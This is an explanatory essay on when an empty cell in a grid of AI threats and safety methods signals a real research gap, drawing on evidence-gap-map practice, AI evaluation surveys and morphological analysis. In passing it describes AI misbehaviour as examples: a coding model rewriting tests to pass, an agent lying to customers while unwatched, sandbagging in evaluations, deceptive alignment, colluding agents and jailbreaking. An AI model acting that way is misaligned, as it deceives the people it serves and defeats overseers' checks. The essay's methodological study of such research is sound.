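# Empty cells in grids of AI threats and safety methods: when a blank is a research gap

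## What does it mean to read a research gap off an empty cell?

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its literature is spread across academic conferences, company reports and blog posts, and people who want an overview often build a grid, a table whose rows are one list of categories, such as threats, and whose columns are another, such as methods. They sort existing work into the cells where rows and columns meet, and leave a cell empty if they have no work to record there. Many authors then call the empty cell a research gap, meaning an area where nobody is working but somebody should be.

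In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) built a grid of this kind from 100 empirical studies of children and teenagers who use or encounter AI. They crossed types of countermeasure with types of risk, and noted whether researchers had only proposed each countermeasure, had built it, or had evaluated it. Four of the 23 standard types of countermeasure they looked for appeared in none of the studies. One was model alignment, which means getting a model to act in line with human intentions. How much a reader can learn from an empty cell is less obvious than it may seem, though they write that "the empty cells are equally informative."

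### Terms

A threat model is an account of what could go wrong with an AI system, why, and how that would lead to harm. For example, a company trains an AI agent to raise sales, the agent finds that lying to customers raises them, and the lying goes on for months because nobody reads its messages. *Solving the Right Problem*, a literature review under way by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, uses the term more narrowly, only for accounts of how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. Some researchers use it for the whole space of threats, and others for one item in that space.

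A failure mode is one specific way a system goes wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of goal misspecification, where the objective that developers write down is an imperfect proxy for what they want. A coding model fails this way if it is rewarded for passing tests and learns to rewrite them. A failure mode is usually one step in a threat model, and the same failure mode can appear in many threat models.

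The columns of a grid are either methods or lifecycle stages. A method is a technique for preventing, finding or limiting failures, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. A lifecycle stage is a phase in the making and use of an AI system. Bengio and colleagues' list of stages runs from data collection through training and release to monitoring and updates afterwards. Filtering weapons-related text out of training data belongs to the earliest stage, and watching for misuse belongs to the last.

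### An invented grid

Suppose someone sorts 60 papers into a table by the failure mode they address and the method they use. The table and its numbers are invented.

| Failure mode | Training on human feedback | Red-teaming | Interpretability | Monitoring by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misspecification | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Jailbreaking | (blank) | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Sandbagging | 2 | 5 | 3 | (blank) |
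| Safeguards stripped from a downloaded model | 1 | 4 | 2 | (blank) |

Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Sandbagging means a model performs below its real ability in a test. The bottom row concerns open-weight models. Their developers publish the learned numbers that make the model work, so anyone can download the model, retrain it and remove the safeguards. Training on human feedback rewards a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Interpretability is the study of a model's inner workings. Monitoring by the developer means the company watches traffic on its own servers and steps in, for instance by closing an account.

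Of the three blank cells, the one at the bottom right marks an impossible combination. Once a user runs a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer sees no traffic and has no account to close. Casper and Mindermann (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that people can use such models "without oversight for malicious purposes". Funding could not fill this cell, but widening the column to include cloud companies that host downloaded models for their customers might, because those companies would have traffic to watch.

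The cell for jailbreaking and human feedback is blank even though existing work covers that combination. In the invented literature, several of the 14 red-teaming papers collect jailbreak prompts and then retrain the model on human ratings of its answers to them. The person who built the table allowed each paper only one cell and put these under red-teaming, one column to the right.

That leaves the cell for sandbagging and monitoring, which is open. A developer could compare a model's performance in everyday use with its performance in tests, and suspect sandbagging if it does much better in use. This idea is coherent, but even if none of the other papers tries it, it might still be a poor project, because everyday tasks differ from test tasks and that difference alone could produce the mismatch.

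### Five steps from the blank to the gap

Anyone who points at a blank and says that researchers should fill it is committed to five claims:

1. The authors of the grid recorded no work in the cell.
2. No such work exists.
3. The combination is possible.
4. No work in another cell covers the problem.
5. The work is worth doing.

The blank directly supports only the first claim. It is also indirect evidence for the second, but how strong that evidence is depends on how good the search behind the grid was. The other three need evidence from somewhere else. If each of the four later claims had a probability of 0.8, given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

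Whether an empty cell means that no work exists, or only that none was recorded, depends on where the reviewers searched. Saha and colleagues searched eight venues in human-computer interaction, responsible AI and security, and 71 of their 100 studies came from one conference, CHI. They also didn't count countermeasures that a paper mentions only in its introduction or its review of earlier work. Those rules are reasonable, but alignment researchers mostly publish elsewhere. Of the 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* (2026), 97.1% came from machine-learning and language-processing venues. The blank for alignment is therefore good evidence about what the eight venues publish, but only weak evidence that the work doesn't exist.

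*Whose Safety?* counts peer-reviewed papers, and only 28 of them, 1.3%, deal with control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The count leaves out a good deal of work on these subjects that AI companies and independent groups release without peer review.

*Brainrot* (2026) is a similar case. It searched leading machine-learning and language conferences for papers on deskilling, the loss of human skills through reliance on AI, and found none. Its full title calls the risk overlooked. That may well be true of technical AI researchers, the target of the search, but studies of nearly the same worry have appeared in another community's venues. Saha and colleagues' collection includes studies of children who copied generated text into their creative writing, or asked for complete answers before trying to write a program themselves.

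A cell can also be blank because a survey missed existing work. Faulty code wrongly excluded relevant papers from an earlier version of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), according to a footnote in the paper. Other work never reaches a searchable form. Arb Research, which surveys the field using only public information, concedes that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that somebody can already write a paper about.

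A better search does not settle whether an empty cell's combination is possible. When a thorough search finds nothing, the cell is more likely to be impossible, because nobody publishes on combinations that cannot hold. Suppose a grid has 100 cells, of which 10 are impossible, and a fifth of the 90 possible cells have no work in them. A perfect search would leave 28 cells empty, 18 possible and 10 impossible, so more than a third of the empty cells would be impossible. Morphological analysis, an older technique for listing every combination of categories, includes a check for contradictory pairs for this reason.

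Other cells can be filled in principle but will have few entries almost by definition. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorts 210 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, into a two-by-two grid by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. The quadrant for risks that people both know about and understand holds 170 of them. The opposite quadrant is for "entirely unforeseen behaviors for which no prior data exists". A benchmark normally tests for something its designers thought of, so a low count there is expected. Low counts in the other two quadrants deserve more attention.

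To check whether the topic of an empty cell is covered elsewhere in the grid, you have to read what is in the neighbouring cells, not just their labels and totals. Saha and colleagues found nothing to put under "invasion", a standard category of privacy harm that includes decisional interference, in which a system steers a person's choices. Yet the studies they reviewed repeatedly described AI systems steering children's choices, but under the headings of toxicity, misuse and wellbeing. Someone who read only the privacy categories would have concluded that nobody had noticed the problem. Authors who are unsure about a cell can at least put a question mark in it, as Google DeepMind researchers did in one table.

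Even if the earlier claims hold, it remains to be shown that the work is worth doing, and that depends a good deal on why the cell is empty. Saha and colleagues list several risks to young people for which their collection held no evidence, and they give three explanations. Researchers cannot ethically show children extremist content, though they can use proxies such as incident reports or simulated teenage accounts. Specialists in fraud or public health already study some of the other risks in their own venues. Long-term effects on development need studies that follow children for years, and none of the 100 studies in the collection did so. By their account, a single study in human-computer interaction could address only the ethical obstacle. A funder who treated all three kinds of blank alike and paid for such a study on each would therefore waste some of the money.

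More research may also be the wrong remedy. Casper and Mindermann judge the science on AI-generated sexual images of children to be comparatively mature. They say progress is limited by a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. An empty cell there could reflect a real absence of research on a serious problem, and a new paper might still do less good than getting companies to use the tools they have.

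### Why people want grids

People currently want such tables. On one discussion forum, a reader noticed that many new safety organisations were appearing, each working on a slightly different problem. The reader asked whether anyone had systematically mapped them to failure modes such as misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Such a map would show which threat models had good coverage and where gaps remained, so that funders and researchers could set priorities. The reader suggested starting by combining an existing catalogue of risks with an existing list of organisations. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, a long survey of research agendas, wanted a summary that fits on one screen, perhaps a table with the standard alignment problems as one axis.

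The next edition, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, partly addresses this by counting the agendas that bear on each problem. It lists 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for the difficulty of building an agent that accepts shutdown or modification. These counts rest on the compilers' best guess about which problems an agenda would help with if it succeeded, so even a filled cell involves a judgement.

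Grids are attractive partly because they are quick to make. *Evolution of my AI safety threat models* describes how its writer had followed the subject for four years before noticing the lack of a clear answer to what, concretely, the threats were. Listing them took about ten minutes, and the post recommends the exercise to readers who want to sharpen the focus of their own projects. A list of methods need not take much longer. Crossing ten threats with ten methods then gives a hundred cells with no further work, and most of them are combinations that the person making the grid has never thought about.

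The grid is complete only relative to its two lists, though it looks complete because every pair of categories has a cell. If the author forgot a threat, it has no row, so no empty cell marks the omission.

An overview is still useful to newcomers. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI* begins with the complaint that people new to the field find it hard to navigate because there are seemingly countless organisations and kinds of work. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* compares 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and other governance instruments in a matrix because nobody can hold them all in mind at once. A blank in such a table looks like a ready-made project, with its row and column as the title. Sorted research is also useful to funders. Casper and Mindermann first arrange their priorities by stage of work, from risk assessment through development to control after deployment and the resilience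 of society. They then rearrange them by policy area, such as cyber misuse or child safety, partly to inform research funding.

A list can map the field without producing any empty cells. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, an AI safety research centre, is a single list of 31 topics under eight headings. Its categories are research areas, "not threat models or model lifecycle stages", and some of them overlap. Failure modes such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward, appear in the same list as techniques such as debate between models. The author warns that the amount of detail on a topic reflects familiarity with it, not its importance, and expects to have left out important topics by accident. A single list has no intersections, so an omission does not show up as an empty cell that readers could mistake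 for a research gap.

A commenter soon turned the list into a spreadsheet, added columns for each topic's foundational papers, active academic labs and contribution to reducing catastrophic risk, and invited readers to help fill them in. Most of the table started out blank because nobody had yet typed in an answer.

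## Who draws conclusions from empty cells, and what do they conclude?

Researchers in health, social policy and international development have inferred research gaps from empty cells for about two decades, and some have written rules for doing so. They call their grids evidence and gap maps. Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, trace the earliest ones to 2003, when a research centre at Yale published one on complementary medicine. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, or 3ie, which promotes evidence-based policy in developing countries, published its first in 2010, on how agricultural projects affect health and nutrition. A survey that Saran and White cite found 73 maps in international development alone, and funders had commissioned half of the completed ones in 2016. The practice continues, with a 2026 update on programmes that address the causes of irregular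 migration listed in the catalogue in 3ie's *Evidence gap maps*.

### How researchers build a map

The rows of an evidence and gap map are usually interventions, such as scholarships or free school meals, and the columns are outcomes, such as attendance or test scores. A study goes into a cell if it measured that outcome for that intervention. The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of research on social policy, has detailed instructions for map-makers. *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map* (White, Albers and colleagues, 2020) calls for the same discipline as a systematic review, a literature survey in which the reviewers fix the search plan and inclusion rules in advance.

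The team first settles the categories, a stage White and colleagues call the most important. They tell teams to start from an accepted international classification, if there is one, and to test it on real studies and with future users of the map. Users tend to press for a category named after their own programme. White and colleagues advise teams to resist, because many narrow categories make a map hard to navigate and leave coders unsure where a study belongs. Their motto is "a few large holes", and they suggest 20 to 25 rows and as many columns, which still makes 400 to 625 cells. Narrow categories also create blanks, because splitting every row in two doubles the number of cells without adding any studies.

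The team next runs documented search terms through several databases, and two people screen the results. Because a map is so broad, they may have 15,000 to 30,000 records to screen, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for an ordinary review. The team also collects the studies included in existing reviews and follows up the references of the most recent papers. Finally, it checks registries of studies in progress, since a funder has less reason to pay for a study that somebody else is already running.

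Then the team codes the studies, assigning each one to one or more cells. White and colleagues recommend defining every label in a dictionary, trying the coding form on 20 to 30 studies, and checking a random sample of records afterwards. Double coding, in which two people sort the same study independently and compare their answers, would catch more mistakes, but it is expensive for a map with hundreds of studies. The whole job takes six to twelve months, and White and colleagues recommend updating the map every year.

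### Two ways for a cell to lack evidence

A cell can lack primary studies, in which researchers collect their own data, or it can have plenty of them but no good review that combines their results. *Effectiveness of road safety interventions*, a plan for a map of that field, calls the first kind "absolute gaps" and the second "synthesis gaps". If thirty trials have measured the effect of scholarships on attendance and nobody has combined their results, a review could add much more than another trial. A review can't fill an absolute gap, because there are no primary studies to combine.

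Some maps contain only reviews, so readers cannot tell whether an empty cell means that no studies exist or just that no one has reviewed them. White and colleagues therefore tell the makers of these maps to call empty cells gaps in evidence synthesis, not gaps in evidence.

They also describe cells that look full but hold no evidence. Suppose a team mapping research from poorer countries finds a review with a worldwide scope. If the team files the review by its intended scope, it appears on the map even if it found no study from a poorer country. White and colleagues report that users who open such a review are "surprised, disappointed or annoyed". They suggest filing reviews by the studies inside them instead. If a cell holds a review but no primary study, they say, readers should conclude that there is no evidence.

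Other map-makers draw finer distinctions between gaps. *Individual factors associated with arterial and limb occlusion pressure* reviews research on exercising with a cuff that restricts blood flow to a limb. Its map separates topics with several conflicting studies from topics with one study or none. Researchers need to repeat the conflicting studies under standard conditions, but on the less studied topics they need basic evidence before anyone can check whether it is consistent. *Conversational Agents for Health and Well-being Across the Life Course*, a plan for a map of research on health chatbots, reports a related limitation. Its team will not judge the quality of individual studies, so it cannot spot gaps in areas with many poor ones.

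### What users are supposed to do about a blank

3ie's *How to use evidence gap maps* gives the most direct advice, which is to focus future impact evaluations (studies of the difference a programme made) on cells that have few or none. This goes straight from the lack of recorded studies to the conclusion that someone should do one. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence Informed Decision Making* is similarly optimistic. It presents maps as a guide to where institutions' resources will have the greatest effect, though a count of existing studies cannot by itself show what another one would achieve.

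White and colleagues are more careful, expecting funders to combine the map with their own knowledge of priorities and treating it as the basis for a consultation. They also conclude that an agency whose programme falls in an empty cell cannot call it evidence-based, and should either switch to something with evidence behind it or start collecting evidence. The point about the label is much easier to defend than a research recommendation, because it requires only that no evidence exists.

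Saran and White add that most maps show what evidence exists but not the findings, and that people who commission maps often misunderstand this. A crowded cell may be full of studies in which the programme failed.

People raised doubts about gap maps at a London event where 3ie launched maps on education, on water and sanitation, and on schemes that help people earn a living. *‘Gap maps’ show the holes in development evidence*, a news report on the event, gives an example from the education map. Researchers had tested whether merit-based scholarships affect attendance and cognitive outcomes, but not whether they affect health or child labour. Both cells are blank, but a reader might well want to know about child labour, since a scholarship could replace a child's wages, while the health cell is less obviously interesting.

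Three speakers at the launch warned against taking such gaps at face value. Ellie Ott of Oxfam pointed out that the maps include only impact evaluations and systematic reviews, so a blank can suggest that nothing is known about a subject when local people know about it or a charity has researched it for its own use. Laura Koch of Britain's Department for International Development said that on seeing the map "it seems obvious that you should try to fill the gaps", but it was not that simple. Her department would also listen to its staff in the countries involved before choosing projects to fund. Nina Marshall of the Economic and Social Research Council thought the real value lay in opening the cells and reading about the individual studies.

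Ott's objection limits what a blank can mean. If only rigorous studies may enter a cell, an empty cell means only that no rigorous study exists. That is much more useful to somebody planning a trial than to somebody deciding whether a programme is a reasonable bet.

Many makers of evidence maps report research gaps without first explaining when an empty cell counts as one, even though their field has the most developed rules for searching and sorting. *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, a systematic review of published maps, found that 125 mentioned gaps in their discussion sections but only 49, about a third, did so in their methods. Finding gaps was not a stated aim of 77 maps, more than half. The chatbot plan, by contrast, states that research gaps "do not necessarily translate to research needs" and that anyone setting priorities should also consider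 relevance and potential impact.

### AI evaluations: what the inclusion rules leave out

AI researchers have built similar grids, mostly with simpler procedures. They have mapped governance documents by lifecycle stage, the output of three AI companies by research area, and the security of AI agents. Two other teams asked which risks AI developers can test for.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) collected every safety evaluation of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) that they and their reviewers knew of on 10 October 2023. They sorted the evaluations by six areas of harm, by type of output and by what they called layers. For misinformation, a test at the capability layer checks whether a system produces falsehoods, a study at the human interaction layer checks whether people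 believe them, and a study at the systemic layer looks for wider effects, such as on public trust in the media.

Three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text, four dealt with audio and none with video. Few went beyond the capability layer. The team identified a coverage gap, with few or no evaluations for several known risks. The shortage was worst for leaks of private or hazardous information, threats to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. The team also found gaps in the fullest category, which covers how systems represent social groups. Of its 83 evaluations, 60 covered only text and 17% covered bias about binary gender and occupation. Religion, age, nationality, disability and social class got little or no attention.

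Where a cell was blank, Weidinger and colleagues called the absence of evaluations "a clear signal" that nobody could currently evaluate the risk in generative systems. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that they did not assume their collection was complete. A list of what one group knows about is decent evidence when the group is large and works at a leading lab, but it is not the documented search that Campbell asks for. They also acknowledged that they did not record what kind of input a system took and that the collection was a snapshot of one moment.

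The video column shows how an inclusion rule can leave cells empty. Weidinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that tests for harmful video existed but did not qualify because nobody had applied them to generative AI. A reader who saw only the grid might have concluded that researchers had to invent video tests from scratch, when they could have started by trying the existing ones on generated video. Researchers would still have needed to do this carefully. In a similar case, the team notes that a hate-speech detector trained on conversations between people may not suit conversations between a person and an AI.

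For audio they made a better argument, because they gave reasons from outside the grid. Systems that generated convincing speech already existed. Other researchers had documented that speech recognition works worse for some dialects, and training recordings probably overrepresent some voices. A speech generator could therefore be expected to serve some speakers worse than others, and the team knew of no evaluation that would detect this. They considered running text tests on transcripts of the audio, but transcripts would lose tone of voice, including sarcasm, and the tests would miss the harm of imitating a real person. They did not run a second search to confirm that the audio blank was real, but they showed that filling it was possible and worthwhile. They explained that the blank existed because text systems had spread first and attracted the research.

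Nearly three years on, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found a similar imbalance in a different sample. Of its 210 benchmarks, 143 test a model in single, isolated exchanges, although people don't use these systems that way where safety matters. Only 40 fall outside its grid's quadrant for known and well-understood risks. Of those 40, 33 cover risks that people anticipate but do not understand well, such as new kinds of jailbreak. Five cover risks that specialists elsewhere understand but safety testers overlook, and two cover risks that nobody foresaw. The team concluded that the field has structural blind spots.

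The team searched the main machine-learning, language-processing and fairness venues, as well as preprints, for papers with the word "benchmark" and a term such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy" in the title or abstract. They then read the results in batches until new patterns stopped appearing, which qualitative researchers call saturation. This happened after 160 benchmarks, and they went on to 210 to make sure. This is a sensible way to learn what kinds of benchmark exist, but a weaker way to learn how many of each kind exist. When a quadrant holds only two or five benchmarks, a few unread papers could double it. The team acknowledges this, calling its exact counts indicative trends. Its sorting was comparatively careful, since a second author checked every assignment and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

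The quadrant with five benchmarks has a separate problem, which is that the team's search terms include no word for distribution shift or for robustness in general. Distribution shift, in which a model performs worse because it is given data unlike its training data, is the team's main example of a risk understood elsewhere. A benchmark on the subject could enter the sample only if its authors used one of the listed safety terms. The low count is therefore good evidence that benchmark makers rarely present distribution shift as a safety problem, which is the team's complaint, but not that few people test for it.

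The cell for unforeseen risks contains only two benchmarks. In one, researchers had a language model write large numbers of tests and found behaviour they had not anticipated. In the other, researchers watch several models interact and look for problems that a single model would not show. The team argues from these examples that such risks can be discovered with the right methods. An entirely empty cell could not support that argument, because it would contain no example of the work being done.

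Plain counts also leave out how often a risk arises in practice. The team does not weight its grid by frequency, but it does weight some benchmark scores this way. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful or toxic requests and 19.4% of requests for sexual content. In a large collection of real chats, sexual requests were about 42 times as common as hateful or toxic ones. Multiplying failure rate by frequency gives an estimated exposure nearly 170 times as high for sexual content. The team warns that the chats are not a representative sample, so the figure is rough. Even so, ranking blanks by likely exposure could produce a very different order from ranking them by number of benchmarks.

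### AI papers: what keywords and single labels hide

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers instead of tests. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five AI companies or six US universities. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. A language model sorted these into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. Company research concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. They concluded that companies study models before release and neglect what happens once people use them.

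The model could give each paper only one category. The category for risks after deployment explicitly included sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users too readily, but the model filed several papers on sycophancy and persuasion, some of them well cited, under alignment and other headings. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and ran a separate keyword search to find such papers. They also had two language models check the papers filed under testing. The models classed roughly 15 to 35% of these as dealing substantively with deployment, though both left many papers unclassified. Some of the deployment research that seemed to be missing had therefore been filed under other categories.

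The keyword search covered eight areas. In the counts below, a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Behavioural risks | 16 | 6 |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

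Together these make up about 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues call this severe neglect by the companies and list significant gaps in healthcare, finance, misinformation, persuasive and addictive features, hallucinations and copyright. If anything, the table overstates the amount of safety research, because the search included papers that are not about safety. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were safety papers.

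Comparing universities with companies is more informative than the raw counts. The universities published about 2.3 generative AI papers for every company paper. The ratio rises to 6.6 for misinformation and 5.9 for medical contexts, so the companies publish unusually little on these topics even for their smaller output. They publish nearly as much as the universities on accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, so hallucinations are a poor example of corporate neglect, even if the total number of papers is too low.

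The smallest counts depend heavily on the choice of search keywords. Strauss and colleagues report that none of the behavioural papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Their search terms for this area are variants of "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward hacking". A paper on lonely users who become attached to a companion chatbot could easily contain none of them. The copyright terms include "copyright law" and "data attribution", but a study of models that reproduce their training text might use the term "memorisation" instead. The team adjusted for the single-label rule but reports no comparable check on the keywords, such as reading a random sample of the papers the search rejected.

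The sample also leaves out research groups beyond the eleven institutions, so a hospital team elsewhere that tested a medical chatbot would not appear. It excludes the system cards that Anthropic and OpenAI publish to describe a new model and its testing, too. Ott raised a similar problem about internal research at charities, and Strauss and colleagues themselves point to signs that companies are keeping more of their findings private. An empty cell for company research may therefore mean either that the company did no work or that it published none.

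Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps to a lack of access to data. Companies hold the records of how people use deployed systems and have commercial reasons not to publish bad news, while outside researchers would be willing to do the studies but lack the data. The team therefore recommends giving vetted researchers access to usage records, with legal protection for the companies that share them. If they are right about the cause, funding an outside group without that access would do little to fill the cell.

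### Testing a blank against a baseline

When a group of papers is small, some topics will be missing from it by accident. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, tested statistically whether some of their blanks could be accidents of this kind. They compared AI ethics, which has mostly studied injustice and harms that AI already causes, with AI safety, which has mostly tried to anticipate dangers from AI capabilities. Their collection of 3,555 papers has 1,775 on ethics and 1,780 on safety. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own, so they extended an earlier collection of safety papers with work from 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints.

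The two researchers listed risks and mitigation strategies separately for each field, with 60 risks and 79 strategies for ethics and 56 risks and 70 strategies for safety. One of them then read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's lists and then from the combined lists. This let an ethics paper count under a safety heading, and the overlaps were substantial. Both fields study opaque models, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, and both try to learn what people value and how to build it into a system.

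They also report topics that only one field covers, such as people's lack of recourse against automated decisions (ethics) and AI agents that collude with one another (safety). But their own paper contradicts at least one of these blanks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data) among the methods exclusive to AI safety, but in their discussion of overlaps they name it as a focus of both fields and cite a paper about it from an ethics conference.

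The statistical test concerns papers that try to connect the fields. A language model scored every available paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions, and again on how far it brings the concerns of both fields together. The 59 papers that scored at least 3 on both scales count as "critical bridging". Papers that scored low on both count as "disengaged" and made up 95.4% of the total.

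None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness and adversarial resilience, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile, but 20.19% of the disengaged papers did. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers would have covered the subject, and the probability of finding none would be 0.7981⁵⁹, or roughly one in 600,000. The difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

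That correction changed the conclusion about another blank. None of the 59 papers addressed noise and outliers in data either, whereas 12.27% of the disengaged papers did, a rate that would imply about seven of the 59. The correction holds each cell to a stricter standard because anyone who tests dozens of cells will find a few that look striking by luck. After correction, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not count it as significant.

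They also argue for filling the robustness cell, citing evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Safeguards from one field can therefore interfere with safeguards from the other, and they propose systematic studies of these conflicts and of who is harmed by them. They offer a specific project with a stated benefit, which most reports of empty cells do not.

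Their labels are less reliable than their statistics. They acknowledge that nobody independently checked the categories their one annotator assigned. To check the model's scores for engagement and integration, they read and scored 272 papers themselves. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The lower figures are the better guide to the model's reliability, because the revised scores were no longer independent of the model.

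The robustness cell may also be empty partly because of how they defined bridging. To qualify, a paper must discuss the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and engineers who write about robustness seldom discuss any field's positions. A paper on making a medical classifier equally robust for patients of every ethnic group would not count if it didn't discuss ethics or safety as fields. The test rules out chance as the reason for the zero, but it can't show whether the research is missing or the definition of bridging tends to exclude it.

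## How does morphological analysis decide which combinations to keep?

A statistical test can show that chance does not explain an empty cell, but it assumes the cell can be filled. Morphological analysis can check that assumption. Its users list every combination of a problem's features, then remove those whose features cannot coexist. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), promoted the method for about forty years until his death in 1974. Tom Ritchey, who worked at Sweden's defence research establishment, later developed a computer-aided version for policy problems.

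### Zwicky's box

Zwicky (1948), in *Halley lecture*, called the method "nothing more than an orderly way of looking at things". Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, sets out the procedure in five steps:

1. State the problem precisely.
2. List the parameters, meaning the features that might affect the solution, and the values each one can take.
3. Build a box that contains every combination of one value from each parameter.
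4. Evaluate each combination against the purpose.
5. Choose the best ones and carry them out.

Ritchey calls each combination a configuration. He gives the example of energy that starts in one form, is converted to a second and is stored in a third. If each form can be kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 configurations. Kinetic to electrical to chemical could be a hydroelectric plant that charges a battery, and chemical to thermal to kinetic could be a combustion engine that spins a flywheel. Many of the other configurations don't match any familiar machine.

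Zwicky treated unfilled combinations as ideas for inventions, especially in jet and rocket propulsion. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reproduces a classification he published in 1962, whose six parameters give 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 theoretically possible propulsion systems. He had begun this work during the Second World War, while directing research at the rocket company Aerojet. In *The March Into Inner and Outer Space* (1961), Zwicky recalled that a survey of all chemically powered jet engines led him in 1943 to conceive of several that would run under water.

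An ordinary jet engine can't run under water because it burns its fuel with oxygen from the air. TIME's *Underwater Jet* (1949) explained how Zwicky solved this problem. His engine took in water at the front and mixed it with a fuel that reacts violently with water. The reaction produced heat and hydrogen, and the expanding mixture shot out of the back. Water and jet propulsion are incompatible only if the fuel needs air, so changing a third parameter, the fuel, made the combination possible.

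In the same year, Zwicky proposed a "terrajet" to travel through solid earth. Eighteen years later, he wrote that nobody had developed such a vehicle and that nobody else seemed to have considered one seriously. He could not have learned from the box alone which idea would work, and he didn't expect to. He said in the Halley lecture that limits on time and money force a choice among the solutions.

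The underwater jet was also less neglected than it might have looked from inside Aerojet. Baronowski (1944), in a Caltech thesis on the subject, mentioned several other investigators and thought a Westinghouse group was perhaps doing the most extensive work. Rocket research was mostly secret during the war, so a search of published papers would probably have missed much of this work.

Zwicky was bolder in astronomy, where he took an unfilled box as a reason to search. In Engineering and Science's *Remembering Zwicky*, his colleague Jesse Greenstein recalled his belief that if something was possible, nature would have produced it and scientists should go and find it. This belief led him to consider black holes, but also "pygmy stars", which do not exist. A combination can pass every known check and still not correspond to anything real.

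### Checking pairs instead of whole combinations

Zwicky's fourth step soon becomes impractical. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the example of seven parameters with six values each, which make 6⁷ = 279,936 configurations. A person who spent one minute on each, eight hours a day, would need 583 working days to examine them all.

Russell Rhyne and Ute von Reibnitz independently developed a shortcut in the 1980s. If two values contradict each other, every configuration that contains both fails, so analysts need only check the values in pairs and have a computer delete the configurations that contain a contradictory pair. Ritchey named this step cross-consistency assessment.

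Suppose there are n parameters, with v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₙ values. Then:

- The number of configurations is the product v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ.
- The number of pairs to check is the sum of vᵢ × vⱼ over every two different parameters i and j.

Seven parameters with six values each can be paired in 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 ways. Each pair of parameters has 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of values, so there are 21 × 36 = 756 pairs of values to check, which takes about twelve and a half hours at a minute each. Ruling out one contradictory pair of values removes 6⁵ = 7,776 configurations, because the other five parameters can take any of their values.

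The saving grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, gives these figures for parameters with four values each:

| Parameters | Pairs to check | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 48 | 64 |
| 5 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 7 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 576 | 262,144 |

A facilitator takes a group of specialists through the pairs of values. The group first decides whether two parameters directly constrain each other, and skips all the pairs between them if they do not. Otherwise, it judges whether the two values in each pair can coexist, marking a good fit with a hyphen, a possible but awkward fit with a K, and an impossible one with an X. Once the computer has removed the inconsistent configurations, users can fix one or more values and see which values of the other parameters remain compatible.

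Ritchey used the method in a study of Sweden's bomb shelters after the Cold War. A six-parameter part of the model had 2,304 configurations but only 201 pairs to check, and 45 configurations remained after the check. This is typical, as Ritchey reports that the check often removes 90% or even 99% of a field.

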